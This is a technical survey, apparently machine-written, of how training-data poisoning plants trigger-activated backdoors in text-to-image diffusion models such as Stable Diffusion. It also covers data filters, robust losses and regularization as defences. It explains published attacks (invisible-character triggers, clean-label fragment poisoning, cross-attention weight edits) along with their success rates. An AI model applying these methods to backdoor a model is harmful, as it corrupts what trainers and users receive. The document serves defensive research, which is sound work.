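# Preventing Backdoors in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models During Training: Data Filtering, Robust Training and Regularization

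## How training data can plant a backdoor in a text-to-image model

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on pairs of images and captions, which come mostly from the web and are far too numerous to inspect by hand. Security researchers usually study Stable Diffusion because anyone can download its weights and experiment with them.

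A backdoor is a hidden rule in a text-to-image model that produces an attacker's chosen output, called the target, when a trigger is present and leaves other behaviour normal. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a single character or an image pattern. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) made Stable Diffusion draw the singer Rick Astley instead of boats on a lake whenever a Cyrillic "o" replaced the Latin one in the prompt. In *EvilEdit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made it draw speed limit signs for the words "stop sign". Such a backdoor could cause harm because people use generated pictures to train other systems, including ones that recognise traffic signs.

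Some backdoors enter through the training data. Whoever trains the model can then intervene in the data before the model learns from it, or in the training procedure. Judging either kind of defence requires knowing what the procedure rewards.

### What the model learns from an image and its caption

Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder $\mathcal{T}$ converts a caption into a set of vectors, called the embedding. An image autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent code, and can expand the code back into a picture. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, sits between them.

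One training step starts from a pair: an image $x$ and its caption $y$. The autoencoder's encoder $\mathcal{E}$ gives the latent code $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and the text encoder gives the embedding $c = \mathcal{T}(y)$. The training code then draws a random timestep $t$ and a random array of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mixes noise and latent code:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon$$

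The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so a small $t$ gives a slightly grainy latent and a large $t$ gives something close to pure static. The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and $c$ and guesses which noise went in. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the denoising loss, the squared error of that guess:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

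Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pairs, noise samples and timesteps. In this standard form, the text encoder and autoencoder are pretrained and stay fixed, and training updates only the denoising network. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also uses this form.

Guessing the noise amounts to guessing the picture underneath, since subtracting one from the mixture leaves the other. At small $t$ the network can nearly read the answer off the latent. At large $t$ hardly anything of the picture survives, and the caption is the best clue available. The caption acts on the network through its cross-attention layers, which compute

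$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad K = W_k c, \quad V = W_v c$$

The queries $Q$ come from the noisy latent, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the caption through learned matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, and $d$ is the length of a query vector. For each region of the image, the layer returns a weighted average of the caption's value vectors.

Generation runs the process backwards. The model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. At every step it makes two predictions, one with the prompt's embedding and one with an empty caption $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $s \geq 1$, the guidance scale:

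$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

### One poisoned pair, from the dataset to the picture

A poisoned pair is an image and caption placed in the training data to teach the model something the trainer does not want. For example, a poisoned pair might combine a photograph of a cat in an upturned umbrella with a caption that describes a dog in an umbrella and begins with a zero-width space, which text encoders process but human readers cannot see. The zero-width space is the trigger, and the cat is the target. The poisoning rate is the share of training pairs that are poisoned.

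When this pair comes up in training, the code encodes the cat image, adds noise and passes the dog caption to the network. The network has already learned from thousands of correctly captioned pairs to associate "dog" with dogs, so it predicts the noise as if the image showed a dog. The error is large, and the update shifts the weights towards cat-like predictions for this caption's embedding. If the caption contained only ordinary words, the next few hundred correctly captioned dog pictures would push the weights back. But the invisible character occurs only in poisoned pairs, so the network can lower its error on both groups by using the character as a switch between dogs and cats. The denoising loss doesn't penalize this solution because it has no term for whether a caption is true. Squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average of the noise compatible with its inputs,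 and for captions that combine the trigger with "dog", that average comes entirely from cat images.

Later, a user pastes in a prompt about a dog that contains the trigger character. The prompt shifts the model's prediction towards a cat compared with its prediction for an empty caption, and guidance multiplies that difference at each step until a cat appears. Zhai and colleagues built this kind of backdoor, with some additions to the training loss, and found that the trigger's attention concentrated on the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish a cat from a dog. Their model also drew a kitten when the triggered prompt contained "puppy", a word that never appeared in the backdoor training. The backdoor therefore extended to related meanings, so a defender who found the exact words in the poisoned captions would still not know which other words it affected.

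### Changing the data, the training or the weights

Attacks differ in how much the attacker must control, and many early attacks required a great deal of control. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) sorted five earlier attacks on diffusion models by what they alter. All five changed both the training data and the training objective, and three also changed the sampling process.

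An attacker who can change only the training data has the least power but is also the most realistic threat, since anyone can put a picture on the web. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen et al., 2024) shows that changing the data can be enough. Its attack, SilentBadDiffusion, aims to make a model reproduce a particular copyrighted image that never appears whole in its training data. Each poisoned image-caption pair contains one fragment of that image in a different, innocent-looking setting, with a caption that matches the picture. The victim fine-tunes an existing model, training it further on data that includes these pairs, with the ordinary loss and no interference from the attacker. A prompt that mentions all the fragments then leads the model to reassemble them. A poisoning rate of 0.20% was enough to produce copyrighted images.

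These are clean-label poisons because each caption correctly describes its image, so checking for mismatches does not reveal them. The attack also discards any poisoned image that looks too much like the target, which makes checking for similarity to the target less effective. The trigger is ordinary English. Wang, Shen and colleagues compared five versions of Stable Diffusion and found that the attack worked after fewer training steps on the more advanced ones, which they attributed to better memory and a better ability to combine concepts. If they are right, trainers cannot rely on more advanced models to reduce the problem.

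BadT2I, the attack of Zhai and colleagues, changes both the data and the training procedure. It comes in versions that stamp a small patch into the corner of the picture, swap one object for another, or impose a style such as black-and-white photography. In each version the attacker minimises a weighted sum,

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{reg}}, \qquad L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t,c) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

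with $\lambda = 0.5$. The first term teaches the triggered behaviour. The second compares the model on clean captions with $\hat{\epsilon}$, a frozen copy of the clean network, and penalises any drift. Zhai and colleagues call it a regularization loss, and the name is apt, though the attacker is the one who benefits: the term keeps the backdoor out of sight. After 2,000 to 8,000 training steps on Stable Diffusion v1.4, the trigger produced the target in 88.5% to 98.8% of cases for the patches, 65.8% and 73.0% for two object swaps, and 60.1% to 75.7% for the styles, with almost no loss of quality on ordinary prompts.

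Zhai and colleagues tested how much of the patch backdoor comes from the poisoned data and how much from the extra loss. When they trained on poisoned data with only the plain denoising loss, the model still learned to produce the patch, and did so more faithfully at higher poisoning rates. But the patch always matched the target less closely than with the added loss, and image quality on clean prompts was worse. When the trigger was the phrase "I love diffusion", plain poisoning produced a backdoor that also activated on prompts with only some of those words. BadT2I's main results therefore describe an attacker who controls the training. The same poisoned data would work less well against a trainer who uses an ordinary loss, so a defence that faces only plain poisoning faces a weaker attack.

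The attack by Struppek and colleagues fine-tunes only the text encoder, not the denoising network. One loss term trains the encoder to give any prompt containing the trigger the same embedding that the clean encoder gives the target description. A second, the utility term, keeps the embeddings of clean prompts where they were. The attacker needs a collection of English sentences but no images. Planting a single backdoor took under two minutes, and one encoder could hold 32 of them. A company that uses the encoder in its own system gets the backdoor, however carefully it has cleaned its training images.

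EvilEdit plants a backdoor without training. Wang, Guo and colleagues edit the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ in a finished model so that they map the trigger phrase to where the original matrices mapped the target phrase. A penalty keeps the new matrices close to the originals. The problem has an exact solution, so computing the new weights takes about a second and requires no data. The edit changes 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target, the attack succeeded every time. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also treats planting a backdoor as a light edit of cross-attention, but uses the meaning of a prompt as the trigger.

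A defender who controls training can remove poisoned pairs from the data or train in a way that limits their effect. An attack on the training procedure fails if the defender runs trusted code from trusted starting weights, because the attacker can no longer add a loss term and can only tamper with the data. But BadT2I applies when the victim has outsourced training or downloaded a pre-trained model, and in both cases the defender has already given up part of that control. No data filter or loss function can prevent someone from editing the weights after training.

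Struppek and colleagues point out one indirect exception. A backdoor cannot make a model draw something it never learned to draw, so keeping violent images out of the training data, for example, also blocks backdoors with violent targets, even those in the text encoder. They add that filtering large datasets without human supervision is not trivial.

### Stand-ins for backdoors

Experiments on triggered backdoors in text-to-image models are scarce, and much of the evidence about defences comes from related problems in which bad training data also leads to bad images. How far those results apply to backdoors depends on how the problems differ.

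The attack most similar to a backdoor is concept poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts what the model draws for an ordinary word, as Nightshade does. In one example, Pan and colleagues put a small patch on pictures of other things, captioned those pictures "A photo of a garbage truck", and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a small ten-class dataset at a poisoning rate of 10%. Of 1,000 pictures that the model then generated for the garbage-truck prompt, 54% showed the wrong thing with the patch, and 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the patch, although no garbage truck in the training data had one. Only 26.1% were normal. The model drew the other classes as well as before. Pan and colleagues call the patch a trigger, following older work on image classifiers, where a patch on the input activates the backdoor. A text-to-image model takes no picture as input when it generates, so here the patch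 appears only in the output and activates nothing.

Concept poisoning is much easier to notice than a backdoor, since it affects anyone who asks for a garbage truck. The poisoned pairs also conflict with clean pairs that use the same word. A defence can exploit that conflict, for instance by flagging images that look unlike others with the same caption. Clean pairs don't contain a rare trigger, so a defence that works against concept poisoning may work less well against a backdoor. The attack in *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) is even further from the definition of a backdoor because it makes a model add a company's logo to its pictures without any text trigger.

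Random corruption, such as mismatched captions or files damaged by noise, is unintentional, and its errors are inconsistent. These errors tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas poisoned pairs reinforce the same association, so a model can learn it from only a few of them. Evidence that a training method tolerates random errors therefore doesn't establish that it can resist a small, consistent set of poisoned pairs.

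Protective perturbations are faint changes that artists and other owners make to their images before publishing them, so that a model fine-tuned on those images learns the style or the face badly. Wang, Shen and colleagues mention perturbations and watermarks among the measures under study for protecting copyrighted work. The owner wants the learning to fail and isn't trying to plant a trigger or a hidden output. Removing such perturbations shows that a method can undo a pattern in the pixels, but that is little help when the poison lies in the pairing of normal pixels with a chosen phrase.

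### Prevention, repair and screening

Prevention aims to keep the backdoor out of the finished weights by acting before or during training. A data filter scores training pairs and removes or repairs suspicious ones before they are used. A robust loss limits how much any single example can change the model. Defenders use regularization, a penalty or constraint, to discourage certain solutions, such as those where a small change in the caption abruptly changes the output. Condition perturbation randomly alters the caption or its embedding during training so that the network cannot rely on one exact token.

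Repair tries to remove a backdoor from a model that may already contain one. The simplest method is to train the model further on clean data, but this often fails to remove the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model for another 10,000 steps and the patch still appeared. It vanished quickly once they put the trigger into the captions of clean images, at the same position the attack had used, but a defender can do that only after discovering the trigger. EvilEdit's backdoor also survived 1,500 steps of fine-tuning. Wang, Guo and colleagues give its success rate afterwards as up to 90% in their introduction and up to 80% in their section on robustness.

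Screening examines prompts when users submit them and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) looks for triggers by scaling the model's cross-attention. The model's operator can screen prompts without access to the training data, but the backdoor remains in the weights and in every copy of them.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the attacker's target. Researchers can count these cases directly for an image classifier, but for a text-to-image model they must first determine whether each image contains the target, and they usually use another network to do so. According to the appendix of *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, the networks that checked for patches and styles were right over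 95% of the time, and those that checked for swapped objects were right over 90% of the time. Struppek and colleagues argue that a success rate describes such attacks poorly because the outcome is more a matter of quality than of yes or no, so they report similarity scores instead.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested BadT2I as a rival method and recorded 47.5%, lower than every figure its inventors reported. Their test differed from the original: they generated 1,000 images from a single short prompt and used a classifier to check for a zebra. A defence should be compared almost exclusively with an undefended model in the same experiment.

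Image quality usually means the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A standard image-recognition network turns a set of real images and a set of generated ones into vectors, and the FID measures how far apart the two clouds of vectors lie:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance for the real images, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those for the generated ones, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, but absolute values again depend on the set-up. Clean Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 12.97 in the tests of Zhai and colleagues and 17.05 in those of Struppek and colleagues, although both used 10,000 captions from the same public collection. That gap is several times larger than any change caused by BadT2I, whose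 backdoored models scored between 12.75 and 13.44, so a normal FID does not show that a model is clean.

Text-image similarity, often called the CLIP score, measures how well a picture fits a description. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, trained to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A high score between a clean prompt and its picture means that the model still works normally, and a high score between the target description and a picture generated from a triggered prompt means that the attack worked.

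A data filter's recall is the share of poisoned pairs that it catches. Its precision is the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned, and its false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it wrongly flags. Because poisoned pairs are rare, a filter can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have low precision. Suppose a dataset of one million pairs has a poisoning rate of 0.20%, the rate in the SilentBadDiffusion experiments, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The filter catches 1,800 of the 2,000 poisoned pairs but also removes 49,900 clean ones, so its precision is about 3.5%. These measures don't show whether the remaining 200 poisoned pairs are enough to plant the backdoor. Finding that out requires training the model on the filtered data and testing the trigger.

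Most filters give each image-caption pair a suspicion score and remove the pairs that score above a threshold chosen by the user. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a filter's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Because the average includes thresholds that would discard half the dataset, a filter can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the poisoned pairs at any false positive rate a trainer could accept.

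## What theory says about preventing a trigger from being learned

The output that minimizes the denoising loss is known for every input, so we can work out what a network trained perfectly on a poisoned dataset would produce. The derivation below is based on the training objective, not on experiments, and assumes unlimited training and a network flexible enough to produce the best output for every input.

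### The average that minimises the loss

Fix a noisy latent $z_t$, a timestep $t$ and a caption embedding $c$. Many combinations of image and noise could have produced this input. For any prediction $f$, the expected squared error splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f-\epsilon\rVert^2 \mid z_t,t,c\right] = \lVert f-\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid z_t,t,c]\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\epsilon \mid z_t,t,c)$$

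Only the first term depends on $f$, and it vanishes when $f$ is the average noise given the latent, timestep and caption. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives this result for the common versions of the diffusion loss, without a caption. *Generative AI for fast and accurate statistical computation of fluids* (2024) covers a denoiser that also receives side information, such as a caption. A short proof in *JAMUN* (2024), a paper on molecular simulation, uses the fact that the total loss is a sum over inputs, so the ideal network minimises it at each input separately. This matters for defences because what the ideal network learns for one caption does not constrain what it learns for another.

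Now let a share $\rho$ of the training pairs be poisoned. The best prediction becomes a weighted average,

$$\epsilon^*(z_t,t,c) = (1-\pi)\,\epsilon_{\text{clean}} + \pi\,\epsilon_{\text{poison}}, \qquad \pi = \frac{\rho\,p_{\text{poison}}(z_t,c)}{\rho\,p_{\text{poison}}(z_t,c) + (1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(z_t,c)}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{clean}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{poison}}$ are the average noise within each group, the two densities $p$ measure how often each group produces this input, and $\pi$ is the probability that the input came from a poisoned pair. If the caption contains a trigger that no clean caption contains, $p_{\text{clean}}$ is zero, so $\rho$ cancels and $\pi$ equals 1. The ideal network then reproduces the target for triggered captions, no matter how low the poisoning rate is.

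Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for conditional generative models in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. If clean inputs never vary in some direction, a trigger that shifts the input in that direction succeeds, however small the shift. An attack succeeds if, as the dataset grows, the backdoored model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs. They tested this on a small diffusion model that draws handwritten digits from a class label. They added an eleventh label, "10", and paired it with sevens that had a square in the corner. The model learned the new label and still drew the ordinary digits well. An unused label is about the simplest possible rare trigger, and a phrase inside a sentence is harder to isolate.

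### When the trigger is an ordinary word

Suppose a corpus of one million pairs contains 200 poisoned ones, whose captions all include a word that also appears in 2,000 clean captions. The poisoning rate is 0.02%, but the poisoned pairs supply 200 of the 2,200 images for that word, or about 9%. While the latent is almost pure noise, $\pi$ is close to 9% and the prediction leans towards the clean images. As a picture emerges, the latent resembles one group more clearly and $\pi$ moves towards 0 or 1. Exact sampling without guidance would therefore give the target in about 9% of pictures.

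The garbage-truck experiment of Pan and colleagues roughly fits this account. Its poisoning rate was 10%, so if the ten classes were equal in size, about half the garbage-truck captions had the wrong image. The model drew the wrong thing about half the time.

Real words are often rarer than the one in the example. *Nightshade* (2023) counted words in LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million pairs. Ten concepts that people commonly use in prompts appeared in 0.07% of captions on average, and six of the ten in 0.04% or less. At 0.07%, a corpus of one million pairs has 700 clean pairs for the word, so the same 200 poisoned pairs would supply 22% of the word's images. The attacker still has to compete with those clean pairs, which a rare trigger avoids. *Silent Branding Attack* describes putting a phrase such as "4K, high quality" only in the poisoned captions. Users often type the phrase, but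 no clean training image interferes with what the model learns from it.

### What each kind of defence can change

A data filter changes the distribution that the network learns. Suppose a filter removes 90% of 200 poisoned pairs, leaving 20. The poisoned share of pairs containing the ordinary word drops from 9% to about 1%, but the share for the rare trigger stays at 100% because the 20 remaining pairs are still the only ones that contain it. In the ideal case, the filter has to remove every poisoned pair to prevent the network from learning the rare trigger.

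A defence needs some property by which to recognise poisoned examples. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no such property exists in general. They pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the correct labels in place. An image classifier trained on the result was then more likely to predict "cat" when another animal wore a hat. Nothing in the data separates this trigger from a natural but uncommon feature, so every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. The same problem arises with captions, where an attacker's phrase and an obscure painter's name can both occur 200 times, always with the same kind of picture.

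A robust loss such as the pseudo-Huber loss grows like squared error for small errors and only linearly for large ones. If a single number is fitted to 2,000 clean examples with the value 0 and 200 poisoned ones with the value 1, squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.09. Absolute error is smallest at the median, 0, so the poisoned examples have no effect on the result. But if the trigger is rare, only the 200 poisoned examples contain it, and their mean and median are both 1.

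Poisoned pairs are still outliers in the dataset as a whole, and a robust loss limits the effect of their large initial errors. This slows the learning of the backdoor, which could matter in a short training run. But it also slows the learning of any new word, and the errors shrink as the prediction approaches the target, until the limit no longer applies.

Regularization can do what the other two cannot, because it ties the prediction for one caption to the prediction for another. A penalty on the network's sensitivity to the caption embedding is

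$$R(\theta) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\partial c} \right\rVert_F^2\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength and the squared norm adds up the squares of all the partial derivatives. Small random noise added to the embeddings has a similar effect, to a first approximation.

A calculation with two captions shows how this helps. Caption $c$ has $n$ clean pairs, whose average noise is $a$. Caption $c'$ is the same text with the trigger added, and has $m$ poisoned pairs whose average noise is $b$. Replace the derivative with the slope between the two captions and minimise

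$$n\lVert f-a\rVert^2 + m\lVert f'-b\rVert^2 + \kappa\lVert f'-f\rVert^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\beta}{\lVert c'-c\rVert^2}$$

over the predictions $f$ and $f'$. When $n$ is much larger than $\kappa$, the prediction for the triggered caption is approximately

$$f' \approx \frac{m\,b+\kappa\,a}{m+\kappa}$$

The penalty acts like $\kappa$ additional clean pairs that contain the trigger. As $\kappa$ goes to infinity, the two predictions converge to the average over all $n+m$ pairs, and the trigger has no more effect than an ordinary word. *The Geometry of Noise* (2026) similarly shows that when a network does not receive the noise level, its best prediction is the average over all the noise levels compatible with its input.

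This protection also weakens what the model learns about legitimate rare words. Cutting the weight of 200 poisoned pairs to 9% requires a $\kappa$ of 2,000. At that setting, a dog breed with 200 correct pairs, and an embedding just as close to that of plain "dog", would also keep only 9% of what distinguishes it from a generic dog. A breed with 20 pairs would keep 1%, and the model would draw a generic dog. The penalty is strongest for captions whose embeddings lie close together, so only the distance between embeddings can separate the trigger from the breed. This helps the defender if the trigger is an invisible character that barely moves the embedding, but the attacker can choose a trigger that moves it further.

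The two-caption calculation also makes the penalty look more effective than it is, because in practice the penalty measures sensitivity only at the training captions. A network can be flat around both the clean and the triggered captions, with a steep change in between. *UFID* (2024) detects triggered prompts using this kind of flatness, since small changes to a triggered prompt barely alter the output of a backdoored diffusion model. To penalise the steep part, the trainer would have to measure sensitivity between a clean caption and its triggered version without knowing the trigger.

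### Where real training departs from the ideal

The exact minimiser of the training loss on a finite dataset is a poor image generator. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) derives this minimiser for images without captions. Its estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of the training images, with weights that fall off exponentially with squared distance from the noisy input. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar closed form. When captions are added, a long caption that occurs once has only one image to average, so the ideal network copies that image. Xu and colleagues warn that reaching the optimal loss may mean overfitting. The loss does not determine what the network should produce for a prompt outside the training set. Backdoors, like ordinary prompts, work on sentences the model has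 never seen, and how far they spread depends on how the network generalises.

The number of examples matters too, even when the poisoning rate cancels out. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate a person's face or an art style. They took sets of 400 people or styles with very different image counts, generated 1,000 pictures of each and looked for the count at which the resemblance jumped. The thresholds ran from 112 images for classical art styles to 527 for celebrities, depending on the version of the model. For celebrities in the earlier versions, the threshold was 364 images out of 2.3 billion pairs, or about one in six million. A tiny share can be enough, but there seems to be a minimum count, so a filter might succeed even if it leaves 20 poisoned pairs. These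 thresholds come from comparing different people and styles within finished models, not from retraining, and they do not cover fine-tuning. They also measure how many images a model needs to learn a new face, and linking a trigger to a cat, which the model can already draw, may take fewer.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues quantify the effect of low poisoning rates for binary classifiers. Their upper bound on the error for triggered inputs includes the model's overall error divided by the poisoning rate $\rho$. At a rate of 0.02%, this multiplies the overall error by 5,000, so a model with a small overall error could still have a large error on triggered inputs, which would mean the backdoor had failed. They leave open whether an attack can succeed as the rate approaches zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm.

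The assumption that the network learns each caption separately fails because the text encoder can give different captions similar embeddings. Verma and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion imitated the actress Thandiwe Newton well, although that spelling had only 172 images, compared with 12,177 for the older spelling "Thandie". The two spellings differ by one letter and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so what the model learned under one name carried over to the other. A trigger that changes a caption's embedding this little should likewise produce the same clean behaviour as similar captions, at least until the model has trained on enough poisoned pairs to distinguish them.

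### The trade-off between safety and accuracy in a kernel model

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses poisoning in kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts the value at a new point from its similarity to the training points. He treats it as an exact model of very wide neural networks. The attacker adds $m$ poisoned examples with the label $y_t$, all packed around one point $\zeta$, to a training set of size $n$. A second assumption is that these examples dominate the change at the triggered test point $x_0$, so that interactions with clean examples are negligible. The poison then shifts the prediction by

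$$\Delta f(x_0) = k(x_0,\zeta)\,y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+k(\zeta,\zeta)\,m}$$

where $k$ measures similarity and $\lambda$ is the strength of the ordinary ridge penalty. The shift grows in proportion to $m$ and then levels off. The fraction has the same form as the weight $m/(m+\kappa)$ in the two-caption calculation. With $\lambda$ fixed, the poisoning rate $m/n$ does matter, and it cancels only as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

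Granziol's main result about detection is that the poison can keep its full effect while the slope of the prediction at a triggered input shrinks towards zero. This happens when the triggered input lands very close to the poisoned cluster, relative to the distance $\ell$ over which the kernel treats points as similar. A defender who looks for unusually steep directions in the input therefore misses the poison.

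His proposed defence penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. He proves that a stronger penalty always reduces the model's effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns it can fit, and increases its error on the training data. The theorem covers only one penalty in one model, so it does not establish the paper's broader conclusion that no defence can eliminate poisoning without losing expressive power.

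The argument that the penalty weakens the poison is less secure. The proof covers only the penalty's contribution to training and omits the fitting term, which can restore the sensitivity that the penalty removes. The hidden regime requires a distance much smaller than $\ell$, so a longer $\ell$ should make it easier to reach, but Granziol says that the penalty lengthens $\ell$ and so makes the regime harder to reach. The analysis also ignores the clean neighbours, which protect the triggered prediction in the two-caption calculation.

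The experiments used linear regression on handwritten digits and a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. With an L-shaped mark as the trigger, a poisoning rate of 2%, and random crops and flips of the training images, Granziol obtained these results:

| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
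|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

The strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack after 90 epochs (passes through the training data), but accuracy was almost six points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training five times as long restored some of the accuracy, but also most of the backdoor's effect. This casts doubt on the paper's claim to have produced the first networks immune to data poisoning, and suggests that the penalty works partly by delaying the backdoor.

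Neither the theory nor the experiments involve diffusion models. The squared error in the theory matches the denoising loss, and a caption embedding could replace the input image. But the gradient of the denoising loss depends on the random noise in each training step as well as on the network's sensitivity to the caption, so the same penalty would behave differently. The accuracy and attack figures don't apply to diffusion models, but the trade-off probably does, since it follows directly from the denoising loss in the two-caption calculation.

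### Formal guarantees

No published guarantee appears to protect a text-to-image diffusion model against poisoning. Statisticians do have guarantees for other generative models when a share $\varepsilon$ of the data comes from an arbitrary source. *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (2021) proves that a suitable training objective keeps the estimation error proportional to $\varepsilon$, while maximum likelihood, the standard objective in statistics, lacks this protection. *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination* (2020) shows that in the worst case no method can get the error below $\varepsilon/3$. In *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023), an older type of image generator trained with a robust objective on 80% handwritten digits and 20% random noise produced visibly fewer outliers.

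Bounds of this kind are too coarse for backdoors because they measure error over the whole distribution. At a poisoning rate of 0.02%, a model could generate images perfectly for every clean caption, produce the attacker's target output every time the trigger appears, and still be within 0.02% of the clean distribution.

Certificates against poisoning give a stronger guarantee that a given output will stay the same, or within stated limits, as long as the attacker changes no more than a fixed amount of training data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds all the weights that training could reach under such changes. It claims to cover any model trained with standard gradient methods, which would include a denoising network, but the bound would not help if it were loose enough to include backdoored weights. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning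 Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) uses a diffusion model to clean a classifier's training images, so it is less relevant here than its title suggests.

The closest guarantee for a modern generative model is for text generation. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses a shard-and-aggregate defence, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their outputs, so one poisoned example can corrupt only one model. The paper certifies more than 90% of outputs as valid against nine poisoned examples, over stretches of 20 or more tokens, and reports that the defence cut the success of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so the defence can combine their outputs by vote. Diffusion models make continuous noise predictions, so a diffusion version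 would need something like a median instead. It would also require training many image generators, and an attacker with 200 poisoned pairs could still reach all 100 shards in a 100-shard defence.

Here too, the model would get worse at rare words. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that certificates based on splitting the data assume the model can do well using only features with many examples. A painter with 50 pictures in the training set would be missing from at least half of those 100 shards, so a majority vote would discard the painter's style along with the trigger.

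## Tests of filters that remove poisoned images and captions before training

A data filter can separate poisoned image-caption pairs from clean ones only if they differ measurably. In crude poison the difference is obvious, such as a caption that describes a dog paired with a picture of a cat. Loss filters, alignment filters and automatic recaptioning all rely on this mismatch, so their success depends on how much of it the attacker leaves in the data.

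### Loss filters and alignment filters

A loss filter runs every candidate image-caption pair through a text-to-image model that the trainer already trusts and records the denoising loss, averaged over noise samples and timesteps. Mismatched pairs get a high loss, and the trainer discards every pair above a threshold. This assumes that the trusted model is clean. A company updating its existing model with new data can use that model, unless it was also trained on poisoned data, but a company training from scratch has to use someone else's.

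An alignment filter compares the caption with the image directly, usually by CLIP score, and flags pairs that score low. According to *Nightshade*, collectors of large web datasets already use alignment scores to drop pairs with useless captions and do little other moderation. A loose version of this filter therefore screens crude poison before anyone downloads the data for training.

For both filters, the trainer takes a sample of pairs believed to be clean, decides what share of them it is acceptable to lose, and sets the threshold to match. The University of Chicago team that developed the Nightshade attack chose 10% when testing filters against it. They built Nightshade to deter companies from training on artists' work without permission. Their results are evidence about concept poisoning, not triggered backdoors.

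Nightshade's developers tried two kinds of poison. The crude kind pairs captions about dogs with ordinary pictures of cats. Nightshade proper pairs them with pictures of dogs, whose pixels are changed slightly so that the diffusion model's image encoder produces features like those of a cat. People still recognise a dog, and CLIP's features change little. The developers made 300 Nightshade image-caption pairs for each targeted word. They tested one model that was trained from scratch on one million pairs, and also SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, which they updated with 100,000 new pairs.

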